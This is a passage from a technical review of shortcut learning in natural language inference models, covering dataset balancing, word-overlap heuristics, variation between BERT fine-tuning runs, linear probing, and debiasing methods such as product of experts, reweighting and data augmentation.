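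Gardner and colleagues warn that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence. The high-scoring groups probably also include strong cues such as "nobody", so the averages do not show how much a slight imbalance matters by itself.

### Objections to balancing the data

If every such correlation is an artefact, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until none remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this cannot fully work and would be undesirable if it did. They use a toy dataset of four reviews:

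| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the data pass the single-word test. But a model can still memorise the four two-word phrases and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing word pairs too, and then longer combinations.

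Balancing pairs can also remove everything a model could learn. In the exclusive-or function, the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. If every pair of input values had to occur equally often with each label, no model could learn the function. Similarly, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would remove all the information from any dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove every shortcut and keep what a model needs.

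Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection is that default assumptions are part of understanding language. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader will assume so unless told otherwise. NLI under the PASCAL definition depends on such assumptions because it defines entailment by what a reader would typically infer. But a default can mislead a model when the text provides better evidence, as in the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found, where a remembered fact outweighs the premise. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend defaults only for cases of uncertainty, and would often prefer a model to abstain or ask. They also accept that balancing can remove some shortcuts and improve generalisation.

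Most training gives a model no way to abstain, so it does not discourage guessing from a weak cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky tested a RoBERTa model trained to classify film reviews on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model classified the sentence as positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the three most influential words by each of three measures. As they acknowledge, this one example shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

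### Informative words and words that change the answer

Another way to define an artefact is to ask whether changing the word should change the label. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) uses a small artificial grammar to show that a word can count as an artefact under this criterion but not under the single-word test, or the reverse.

Suppose 40% of restaurant reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. A review that mentions pizza is positive 80% of the time, so "pizza" is informative. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" doesn't make the review negative. Now suppose reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" equally often. "Delicious" occurs as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, so it is uninformative, but replacing it with "disappointing"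 always reverses the meaning.

Eisenstein recommends removing correlations of the first kind, in which a word predicts a label that it should not affect. These are likely to fail on other data, because another group of reviewers may prefer sushi. Finding them requires knowledge of the task, since word counts alone do not show which words should affect the label. The grammar also shows that most words will carry some information about the label, since even in this tiny language, every word is independent of the sentiment only if both the foods and the negations are perfectly balanced.

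NLI fits neither criterion well. "Cat" is a cue for contradiction in SNLI, but changing "A dog is outside" to "A cat is outside" can change the label if the premise describes a dog. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which affect the label but don't determine it alone, are more common in language tasks than irrelevant ones. A model should therefore use the word "cat". It takes a shortcut only when it predicts contradiction without comparing the word with the premise.

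*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text written under more natural conditions. A model that relies on "not" alone to predict contradiction will therefore do well on held-out pairs written by the same workers and worse on other text.

### Why the easy pattern comes first

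Training makes a model likely, though not certain, to pick up a correlation in the data, because each step adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on a batch of examples. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, and the example pushes that label's score up with a strength of 1 − p. Examples that the model already labels correctly and confidently therefore have little influence.

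In the MNLI training data, 2,158 pairs support the overlap heuristic and 261 contradict it. A simplified model could have two labels and one adjustable number, the score it gives to entailment when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. During training, each pair pushes this score towards its own label, with a strength equal to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. If the probability of entailment starts at 0.5, every pair pushes equally hard, and the score rises because most pairs support entailment. It stops rising when the probability reaches 2,158/2,419, or about 0.892. The supporting pairs then push up with a total strength of 2,158 × 0.108 and the contradicting pairs push down with 261 × 0.892, both about 233.

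After that, the loss can fall further only if the model learns something that separates the exceptions from the rest, such as who did what to whom. Learning this improves accuracy very little, because a model that gets all 261 exceptions wrong loses less than 0.07 percentage points on MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. A real network has millions of weights and can learn the heuristic and its exceptions together, but training strongly and consistently favours the heuristic from the first step. In their position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) also trace shortcuts to minimising average loss, and doubt that larger models or simple fine-tuning will easily solve the problem.

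Gardner and colleagues suggest a second reason, based on how often a small change to the input should change the label. For a function f of d yes-or-no inputs, the sensitivity at an input x is the number of single changes that alter the output:

s(f, x) = |{ i : f(x) ≠ f(xⁱ) }|

where xⁱ is x with its i-th entry flipped. The function's overall sensitivity is the largest value over all x. A function that copies its first input has a sensitivity of 1, whereas exclusive-or extended to d inputs has a sensitivity of d, because every flip changes the answer.

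With 100 binary inputs, there are about 10³⁰ possible examples, so a million random ones would almost certainly include no two that differ in a single entry. Those examples don't show how sensitive the correct function is to single changes, and a learner that prefers simple functions can fit them with an insensitive one. Similarly, a training set of sentence pairs rarely contains both "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" as hypotheses for the same premise, so a rule that ignores word order fits nearly all of it. This is an analogy and not a proof, since words are not independent binary inputs and a pretrained network has already learned from other data.

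### Rare counterexamples and pretraining

Pretraining makes a network better at learning from the few exceptions, according to Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned five models on MNLI and measured these accuracies (%):

| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 |
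| BERT-Base | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-Large | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.1 | 77.1 |

The pretrained models generalised to HANS from exceptions in MNLI, which are neutral and contradictory pairs with high word overlap. Tu and colleagues ranked MNLI's neutral and contradictory pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, about as badly as a model with no pretraining. Removing equal numbers of random pairs did not have this effect. Pretraining alone had therefore not taught most of these models enough grammar to handle HANS regardless of what is in MNLI. The removal also made overlap a more reliable sign of entailment in the remaining data, so it would have strengthened the shortcut as well as removing the exceptions to it.

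The exceptions also take longer to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), its accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs levelled off after about three, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap pairs without entailment took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out pairs stops improving, which can be before the model has learned the exceptions.

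Some exceptions are much harder to learn from than others. Quora Question Pairs has 247 non-duplicates whose two questions contain exactly the same words, but pretrained models fine-tuned on it scored only 36% to 43% on the rearranged Quora pairs in PAWS. Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from either HANS or PAWS. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and have more complex structures. Unlike HANS sentences, they do not come from a few dozen templates.

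### A hundred copies of one model

If MNLI rewards handling the exceptions so weakly, how far a model learns to handle them may depend on chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the classification head, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

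On MNLI's matched development set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526, some of which arguably have the wrong gold label.

On HANS, the copies of BERT had fairly similar scores in five of the six main categories. In the sixth, where lexical overlap wrongly suggests entailment, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%, so BERT's 0% on these pairs in the original HANS study was one end of a wide range. Each of the 30 templates has 1,000 pairs, so sampling error is at most about 1.6 points, too little to explain the spread. The result from a single fine-tuned BERT is therefore weak evidence of how BERT in general handles these sentences, and comparing two designs on HANS requires many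 runs of each.

Smaller differences between runs can come mostly from the choice of test pairs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-Base and BERT-Large on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of BERT-Base's test error between runs was 0.80 points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 points with unlimited test pairs. Most of the apparent difference between runs would therefore vanish on a larger test set. For BERT-Large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

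### Separate regions of low loss

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues and asked whether those that fail on HANS are unfinished versions of those that do better, or different solutions. If θ_A and θ_B are the lists of all the weights in two models, one can build models between them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1

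The height of the barrier between two models is the largest amount by which the loss along this line exceeds a linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. If the two models have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, the interpolated loss halfway is 0.42, so if the model there has a loss of 0.60, the barrier is at least 0.18. If there is no barrier, the two models lie in the same region of low loss, often called a basin.

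Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that scored best on the misleading overlap pairs with the five that scored worst. Within each group, the models connected to each other with little or no barrier, but between the groups the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose. Grouping all the models by these barriers produced two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger one take account of grammatical structure but tend to rely on the constituent heuristic instead. A model that scores better on the overlap pairs may therefore be using a different shortcut.

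They found similar clusters among models trained on Quora Question Pairs, where cluster membership predicted accuracy on PAWS. During training, models near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes moved towards the stronger one, while models near the weaker cluster's centre became more firmly part of it. Longer training helped BERT on average in the experiments by Tu and colleagues, but it may therefore do little for some runs.

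*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises this result as showing that dividing the models by HANS score is essentially the same as dividing them by basin. This slightly overstates the evidence. Juneja and colleagues found that the clusters explain some of the long tail of good HANS scores, and that models near the boundary behave in intermediate ways. The clusters also differ in MNLI accuracy, so they may reflect both which strategy a model learned and how well it learned MNLI.

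### What a linear classifier can find

A model that gives wrong answers may still represent the information needed for the right ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) fine-tuned three encoders on MNLI. For each test set, they then trained a new linear classifier on each frozen encoder's vectors, using that set's labels. A linear classifier can succeed only if flat boundaries separate the labels. The table compares the new classifiers' accuracy (%) with that of the original classification head. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and the numerical pairs come from the stress tests by Naik and colleagues.

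| Encoder | HANS, original head | HANS, new classifier | Numerical pairs, original head | Numerical pairs, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 53.5 | 91.1 | 35.1 | 96.3 |
| BERT | 65.0 | 95.6 | 42.6 | 97.4 |
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 95.4 | 59.5 | 98.4 |

BERT scores 65.0% on HANS, the average of 97.7% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer and 32.4% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. When Delbari and Pilehvar shuffled the labels before training the new classifier on BERT's vectors, it reached only 56% on HANS and 52% on the numerical pairs, so its results with the original labels were not just due to an ability to fit arbitrary labels.

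They conclude that the encoder has learned the relevant knowledge but the original head's decision boundary is in the wrong place for these pairs. Two findings support this reading. The pairs became easier to separate as BERT trained on more of MNLI, and they were almost equally separable in two copies of BERT, at 95.5% and 95.0%, even though those copies scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS. A similarity threshold chosen on news can fail on clinical notes in the same way, if the scores separate the pairs but the threshold is in the wrong place.

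The results show that BERT's vectors retain information about word order, since the passive pairs in HANS cannot be separated without it. But the new classifier learned from labelled HANS pairs, which come from 30 templates, each with a fixed label. It could score well by recognising each template and remembering its label. The vectors must distinguish the templates for this to work, but the classifier learned which distinctions matter for entailment from the HANS labels. Its high score therefore does not show that the model could have used those distinctions without the labels.

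The results on PAWS fit this objection, because PAWS pairs have no small set of templates for a classifier to recognise. Delbari and Pilehvar trained BERT on Quora Question Pairs, then trained a linear classifier on its vectors for PAWS. The classifier reached only 61.4%, compared with 57.2% for shuffled labels. But training on Quora may also have taught BERT to discard word order, so the low score does not confirm the objection. On SICK, which is less repetitive than HANS, a new classifier raised BERT's accuracy from 56.4% to 87.4%. But SICK has its own rules for separating neutral from contradiction, which a classifier trained on its labels can learn.

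Delbari and Pilehvar attribute the differences between training runs to the head as well. The loss barriers that Juneja and colleagues found between models suggest that this explanation is incomplete. If two models had the same encoder and differed only in their linear heads, the loss would be a convex function of the head's weights, so a weighted average of the two models' weights could not have a higher loss than the same weighted average of their losses. A barrier therefore means that the encoders differ too, although both could still contain the same information in different forms.

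Delbari and Pilehvar tested whether overlap in the training data causes the failure. They sorted MNLI's pairs into 100 groups by percentage of overlap and kept equal numbers of each label in every group, which reduced the training set from 392,000 pairs to 235,000. BERT's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 48.8% on the misleading HANS pairs but fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on the others, so its overall score dropped from 65.0% to 63.9%. They argue that balancing should have improved the result if the overlap heuristic were the main cause.

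BERT answered "entailment" less often after training on the balanced data. The rate fell from 97.7% to 79.1% on true entailments and from 67.6% to 51.2% on the other pairs, so the gap between them went from 30 points to 28. Overlap in the training data therefore contributed to the excess of "entailment" answers, but removing the imbalance made BERT no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. This is unsurprising if models learn from counterexamples, as Tu and colleagues found, because the balancing deleted pairs without adding any counterexamples. The smaller training set may also have hurt performance, since accuracy on MNLI itself fell by three points.

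Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a model's internal workings should yield predictions that could turn out false, and they rate classifiers trained on internal representations only "maybe" on this standard. Delbari and Pilehvar's reading does suggest such a prediction. If the encoder represents entailment in a general way and only the decision boundary is misplaced, a linear classifier trained on some HANS templates should also work on unseen ones. A classifier that has only learned to recognise individual templates should fail on them.

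## Training changes meant to improve generalisation

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all the training pairs, and on MNLI a shortcut such as word overlap accounts for much of the reduction. Researchers have tried to weaken shortcuts by changing the loss, deleting training pairs or adding new ones. Each experiment compares two copies of a model, trained differently in one respect, on the same out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. A difference in their scores cannot be due to the difficulty of the tests, but it can be due to chance, since copies of BERT with nearly equal MNLI scores differ widely on HANS.

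### Training alongside a model of the shortcut

If researchers already know the shortcut, they can build a bias-only model that receives just the features the shortcut uses, such as the hypothesis without the premise. They then train the main model in combination with it, in what is known as a product of experts. For each label i, they multiply the main model's probability pᵢ by the bias-only model's probability bᵢ and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

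p̂ᵢ = pᵢbᵢ / Σₖ pₖbₖ

The loss is −log p̂ for the correct label, and training updates only the main model. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model gives contradiction 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.32, 0.03 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08. The table shows the loss with and without the bias-only model. It also shows how strongly training on the pair pushes up the score of the correct label, measured as 1 minus that label's probability.

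| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Combined loss | Push, main model alone | Combined push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Entailment | 1.20 | 2.54 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The pair that contradicts the shortcut has almost six times as much influence as the other pair in the product, whereas the two would have nearly equal influence in ordinary training. The main model learns nothing from a pair if the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it trains as usual if the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

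The method would also change what a model learns from word overlap in MNLI. In the simplified model with one adjustable number, ordinary training stops when the probability of entailment reaches 0.892. If a bias-only model already predicts that probability, the combined prediction fits the data when the main model assigns entailment a probability of 0.5. Overlap then no longer shifts the main model's prediction towards entailment, and the main model can lower the loss further only by learning what distinguishes the exceptions.

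Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, train the bias-only model first, then keep it fixed while training the main model. He, Zha and Wang (2019) do the same in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They use the same calculation but describe it as fitting what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at the same time.

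### Results on HANS and the hard subsets

To improve BERT's performance on HANS, two of the teams gave the bias-only model features such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They also tried a simpler method, reweighting, which multiplies each pair's ordinary loss by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. Clark and colleagues set γ to 1, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues set it to 2. With γ = 2, the contradiction in the example above has a weight of 0.04 and the entailment has a weight of 0.81. The table shows accuracy (%) on MNLI and then on HANS.

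| Training | Clark and colleagues | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 / 62.4 | 84.5 / 61.9 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 / 67.9 | 84.2 / 66.3 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 / 69.2 | 84.0 / 69.3 |

Both methods raised HANS accuracy by 4 to 7 points and lowered MNLI accuracy by about 1 point or less. The results in the second column are averages over four runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the bias-only models used the same heuristics that HANS tests, so the gains show that researchers can weaken a shortcut they have already identified. They are weaker evidence that the methods would work on shortcuts nobody has found. Better pretraining helped more. RoBERTa-Base reached 74.1% on HANS after ordinary training in experiments by Tu and colleagues.

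SNLI's hard subset contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Training BERT with a product of experts raised its accuracy on these pairs from 80.5% to 82.2% and lowered its accuracy on the whole test set by only 0.4 points. For InferSent, an older model, reweighting raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 68.9% to 73.1%, but overall accuracy fell much further, from 84.2% to 73.5%. Since about 67% of the test pairs are easy, its accuracy on those must have fallen from roughly 92% to 74%. InferSent became almost equally accurate on easy and hard pairs mainly because it got worse at the easy ones, many of which involve valid inferences.

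The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the bias-only model can do. He and colleagues compared three bias-only models on MNLI, which used only the hypothesis (52.5% accuracy), overlap and negation features (65.4%), and the summed word vectors of both sentences (66.1%). Training ESIM against them lowered its MNLI accuracy from 78.1% to 75.0%, 68.9% and 68.8% respectively. BERT's accuracy fell less, from 84.5% to 84.3%, 81.7% and 82.1%. Summed word vectors contain much of what a sentence means, so a main model that doesn't learn what they already capture may also miss useful information. Clark and colleagues add that the product of experts effectively reduces the amount of training data, because the main model learns little from pairs that the bias-only model already solves.

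### One shortcut removed, others left

A model that stops using one shortcut may use another instead. Stacey and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, as evidence that training against one bias can increase a model's reliance on others. The product of experts does not prevent this, because it makes one cue less useful for lowering the loss but leaves any cue that the bias-only model doesn't use as useful as before.

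Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with a product of experts to reduce its reliance on hypothesis cues, overlap cues or both. The table shows accuracy (%) on the hard pairs from MNLI's mismatched genres and on HANS.

| Trained against | MNLI, hard pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis cues | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Overlap cues | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

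Training against hypothesis cues lowered BERT's HANS score by 1.5 points. This is weak evidence that BERT relied more on overlap, because the standard deviation between ordinary runs was 1.9 points. Training against both hypothesis cues and overlap improved both scores, but it requires a bias-only model for each shortcut.

When He and colleagues trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model, BERT's F1 score on the misleading overlap pairs in HANS rose from 7.8 to 79.8, and its F1 on the true entailments rose from 67.2 to 84.7. These figures imply that its accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from about 4% to 69%, compared with 55% for the best of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT. The improvement was larger than with a bias-only model that used overlap features, even though a hypothesis-only model doesn't see the premise and so can't detect overlap.

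Longer training may explain part of the debiased models' advantage over ordinary BERT. He et al. trained ordinary BERT for four epochs and the debiased versions for eight, because the debiased versions learned more slowly. In experiments by Tu et al., BERT's accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth epoch without any debiasing. A fair comparison would include an ordinary BERT trained for eight epochs.

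The same models improved much less on the stress tests by Naik and colleagues. When a phrase such as "and false is not true" was added to the end of the hypothesis, BERT's F1 on entailments was 2.4 after ordinary training and between 4.3 and 17.9 after debiasing. One of the bias-only models had a feature for negation, but training against that model gave the smallest gain. He and colleagues suggest that such phrases may confuse a model in ways unrelated to the link between negation and contradiction.

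### When the correction goes too far

Multiplying the two models' probabilities is only justified if, among pairs with the same label, the shortcut's features are independent of everything else in the pair. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Clark and colleagues added artificial tokens to MNLI hypotheses. A token at the start usually matched the label, and another at the end showed whether the first was reliable for that pair. The bias-only model used only the first token. At test time, the first token was random.

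The main model overcorrected. When the end token showed that the first token was unreliable, the main model gave the label matching the first token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would give it about 33%. It had learned to lower this probability during training to cancel the bias-only model's influence. Its accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 78.9% for a model whose training data had random tokens.

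Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each input x, by making the combined probability proportional to

pᵢ × bᵢ^g(x)

where the exponent g(x) is a learned number that cannot be negative. This raised accuracy on the artificial data to 75.8%. On HANS, however, it gave BERT only 64.0%, less than the plain product. On some tasks the main model set g(x) close to zero, which switches the bias-only model off and lets the main model learn the shortcut after all. A penalty against this raised the HANS score to 66.2%, but Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the test set, so that figure is probably too high.

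Reweighting can help little when the bias-only model gives the correct label a similar probability for most pairs. In another artificial dataset, the added token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label and left two. The bias-only model then gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 for almost every pair, so all the pairs had nearly the same weight. Reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for ordinary training and 77.3% for the product of experts.

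### Transfer to datasets built for other purposes

HANS and the hard subsets exist to expose particular shortcuts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, asked whether training against hypothesis cues also helps on SICK and JOCI, whose hypotheses did not come from workers writing to a label. They estimated P(y|h), the probability of the correct label y given only the hypothesis h, and gave each training pair the weight

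w = 1 / ((1 − ε)P(y|h) + ε)

With ε = 0, and under certain assumptions about how the bias arose, this weighting is equivalent to training on data whose hypotheses do not reveal the labels. But small errors in the estimates of P(y|h) then have large effects. A pair with a P(y|h) of 0.05 gets a weight of 20, while one with 0.9 gets 1.1. Setting ε to 0.1 reduces the larger weight to 6.9 and barely changes the smaller one.

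The table shows accuracy (%) for DIIN, trained normally and with ε = 0.1. The MNLI column is for the matched genres.

| Training | SNLI | MNLI | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, ordinary | 87.0 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| SNLI, reweighted | 83.6 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 47.8 |
| MNLI, ordinary | 68.5 | 76.2 | 56.7 | 41.2 |
| MNLI, reweighted | 64.2 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 48.8 |

Reweighting lowered accuracy on SNLI and MNLI by about 3 to 5 points, even when DIIN had trained on the other dataset. This fits the idea that transfer between the two depends partly on shared cues. The largest gain, from 41.2% to 48.8%, came on JOCI after training on MNLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on MNLI did worse than chance there, so MNLI's cues point to the wrong labels in JOCI. The gains on SICK are harder to interpret, because always answering "neutral" would score about 57%, close to all four results. DIIN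 did better on both SICK and JOCI with ε = 0.1 than with the stronger corrections (smaller ε) that removed nearly all the hypothesis cues.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on a dozen datasets. Product of experts, a debiasing method, improved accuracy on ten of them by 0.2 to 3.8 points and lowered it slightly on both versions of MNLI. But they tuned the strength of the debiasing on each dataset's development set, which gave the debiased model an advantage over the ordinary one. On SPR, JOCI and FN+, even the improved scores were below the majority baselines that Poliak and colleagues reported.

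### Worst groups, deleted pairs and hidden information

Group distributionally robust optimisation focuses on the kind of pair that a model handles worst. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) divided MNLI into six groups, by label and by whether there was a negation word. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g of a model with weights θ, the method seeks the weights that minimise

max over g of L_g(θ)

Suppose entailments with a negation make up 2% of the data and have an average loss of 1.5, while the other pairs average 0.3. Halving the loss on the smaller group lowers the overall average only from 0.324 to 0.309, but it lowers the worst group's loss from 1.5 to 0.75. According to Stacey and colleagues, the method improved accuracy on the worst group but somewhat reduced overall accuracy, and later work showed that balancing the groups in the training data can also help.

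These methods require someone to name the shortcut or the groups. Some researchers avoid this by using a small model, or one trained on little data, as the bias-only model, assuming it will learn the easiest patterns first. Others train a model once, find the training pairs it gets wrong and repeat those pairs more often in a second round of training. The weakness of repeating these pairs is that the model may have got some of them wrong because they were mislabelled.

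Deleting the biased pairs is simpler but can reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. He et al. removed every MNLI pair that their overlap-based model labelled correctly. BERT's F1 on the HANS pairs with high overlap but no entailment rose from 7.8 to 66.0, but fell from 67.2 to 10.0 on the true entailments. BERT answered "not entailment" to almost everything, because most of the high-overlap pairs left in its training data were not entailments. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%.

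Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, deleted pairs more gradually. They looked for words and short phrases that usually occur in hypotheses with one label, such as "video games", which appears in contradictions 85% of the time. They then removed every training pair with a phrase that occurred with one label more often than a chosen threshold. For comparison, they removed the same number of pairs at random, keeping the same balance of labels. The table shows ESIM's accuracy (%) on SNLI. In this study, a test pair is easy if all such phrases in its hypothesis point to the correct label, and hard if they all point to a wrong one.

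| Threshold | Training pairs kept | Random removal: all / easy / hard | Phrase removal: all / easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.6 / 97.6 / 68.2 | – |
| 80% | 67.4% | 86.9 / 97.3 / 67.9 | 86.2 / 92.1 / 70.9 |
| 70% | 43.8% | 85.9 / 97.2 / 64.2 | 83.8 / 88.2 / 68.8 |
| 60% | 19.8% | 83.6 / 96.6 / 62.2 | 78.6 / 79.4 / 63.6 |
| 50% | 4.0% | 76.8 / 94.6 / 48.9 | 65.3 / 62.5 / 53.8 |

Removing the third of the data with the strongest cues raised accuracy on hard pairs by 2.7 points. With the best threshold, InferSent gained 2.6 points and DAM, which ignores word order, gained 1.0. Stricter thresholds left too little data. Liu and colleagues treat a smaller gap between easy and hard pairs as a sign of less bias, and by that measure the 50% threshold was best, cutting the gap from 29.4 points to 8.7. But ESIM's accuracy on hard pairs was then 14 points lower than with no deletion,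 so the gap is informative only alongside accuracy on hard pairs.

Adversarial removal aims to remove hypothesis cues from the model's internal representation without changing the data. A second classifier learns to predict the label from the hypothesis vector, and training adjusts the encoder to make that classifier fail. Belinkov and colleagues (2019) applied this to InferSent. The two adversarial versions had published scores of 66.3% and 55.6% on SNLI's hard subset, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compare with 68.9% for their own InferSent after ordinary training. They argue that the method also removes information the task requires, since cue words such as "cat" are part of a sentence's meaning. In a comparison by Stacey and colleagues, the method raised an older model's accuracy on MNLI by 1.4 to 1.7 points, but they know of no evidence that it also works for transformers.

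### Edited and generated training pairs

Researchers can change the training data to include the counterexamples that MNLI lacks. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) had people make small edits to existing pairs so that the label changed. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", an editor could change the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" to "There are animals indoors". The two versions have different labels, so the words they share cannot predict the label. The pairs resemble contrast sets, but researchers use them for training instead of testing.

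Counterfactual augmentation has not reliably improved generalisation. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that models trained on counterfactually augmented SNLI data generalised no better than models trained on unaugmented data. Joshi and He (2022) attribute the mixed results to a lack of variety in the edits. For example, there is no reason to expect training on edits that swap "outdoors" and "indoors" to improve a model's handling of numbers or passives.

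Rules can produce edits with less effort. Min and colleagues (2020) swapped subjects and objects in MNLI sentences, producing the kind of exception that HANS tests. BERT scores close to 100% on HANS after training on similar pairs, so a high HANS score after training on such swaps is weak evidence that a model can handle other constructions.

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced WANLI in 2022. It consists of machine-written pairs labelled by people, and can serve as training data as well as a test. Hosseini and colleagues (2024) generated pairs for many subject areas. They first fine-tuned the model that wrote the pairs, because LLMs often mislabel NLI pairs. Stacey and colleagues list both projects among those in which generated data improved robustness. Such projects usually add large amounts of data, so a gain may come from the number of new pairs as well as from their content.

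### Choosing pairs for fine-tuning an LLM

Developers who fine-tune a commercial LLM through its provider usually cannot change the loss, and they pay for every training pair. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept the budget at 10,000 SNLI pairs and changed only which pairs were in it. They replaced up to 500 pairs per label and left the balance of labels unchanged. The replacements came from one of these sources:

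- **Uncertain pairs** are other SNLI pairs for which a fine-tuned model's probabilities have the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.86, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have 0.11.
- **Difficult pairs** are those that the LLM itself rated as hardest on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Misclassified pairs** are those that the fine-tuned model got wrong.
- **Combined pairs** join three hypotheses for the same premise. The label is contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, otherwise neutral if any is neutral, and otherwise entailment.
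- **Simple synthetic pairs** have one-sentence premises that the LLM wrote on a range of subjects.
- **Complex synthetic pairs** have four-sentence premises, with hypotheses that depend on several parts of them.

The LLM labelled each synthetic pair eight times, and Stacey and colleagues kept only the pairs that got the same label every time. The table shows how each replacement changed GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. It also shows, where reported, how often one of the researchers disagreed with the label in a sample of 50 pairs. This disagreement rate was 4% for ordinary SNLI pairs.

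| Replacement pairs | Hard OOD sets | Easier OOD sets | Disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | +1.45 | +0.65 | 24% |
| Difficult | +0.84 | +0.29 | 16% |
| Misclassified | −0.23 | −1.01 | 54% |
| Combined | +1.15 | −0.70 | – |
| Simple synthetic | −0.81 | +3.66 | 4% |
| Complex synthetic | +1.25 | +2.61 | 12% |

More than half of the misclassified pairs had disputed labels, which may be why training on them did not help. About a third of the selected pairs were in both the misclassified and uncertain groups, but choosing uncertain pairs avoided the worst of the errors.

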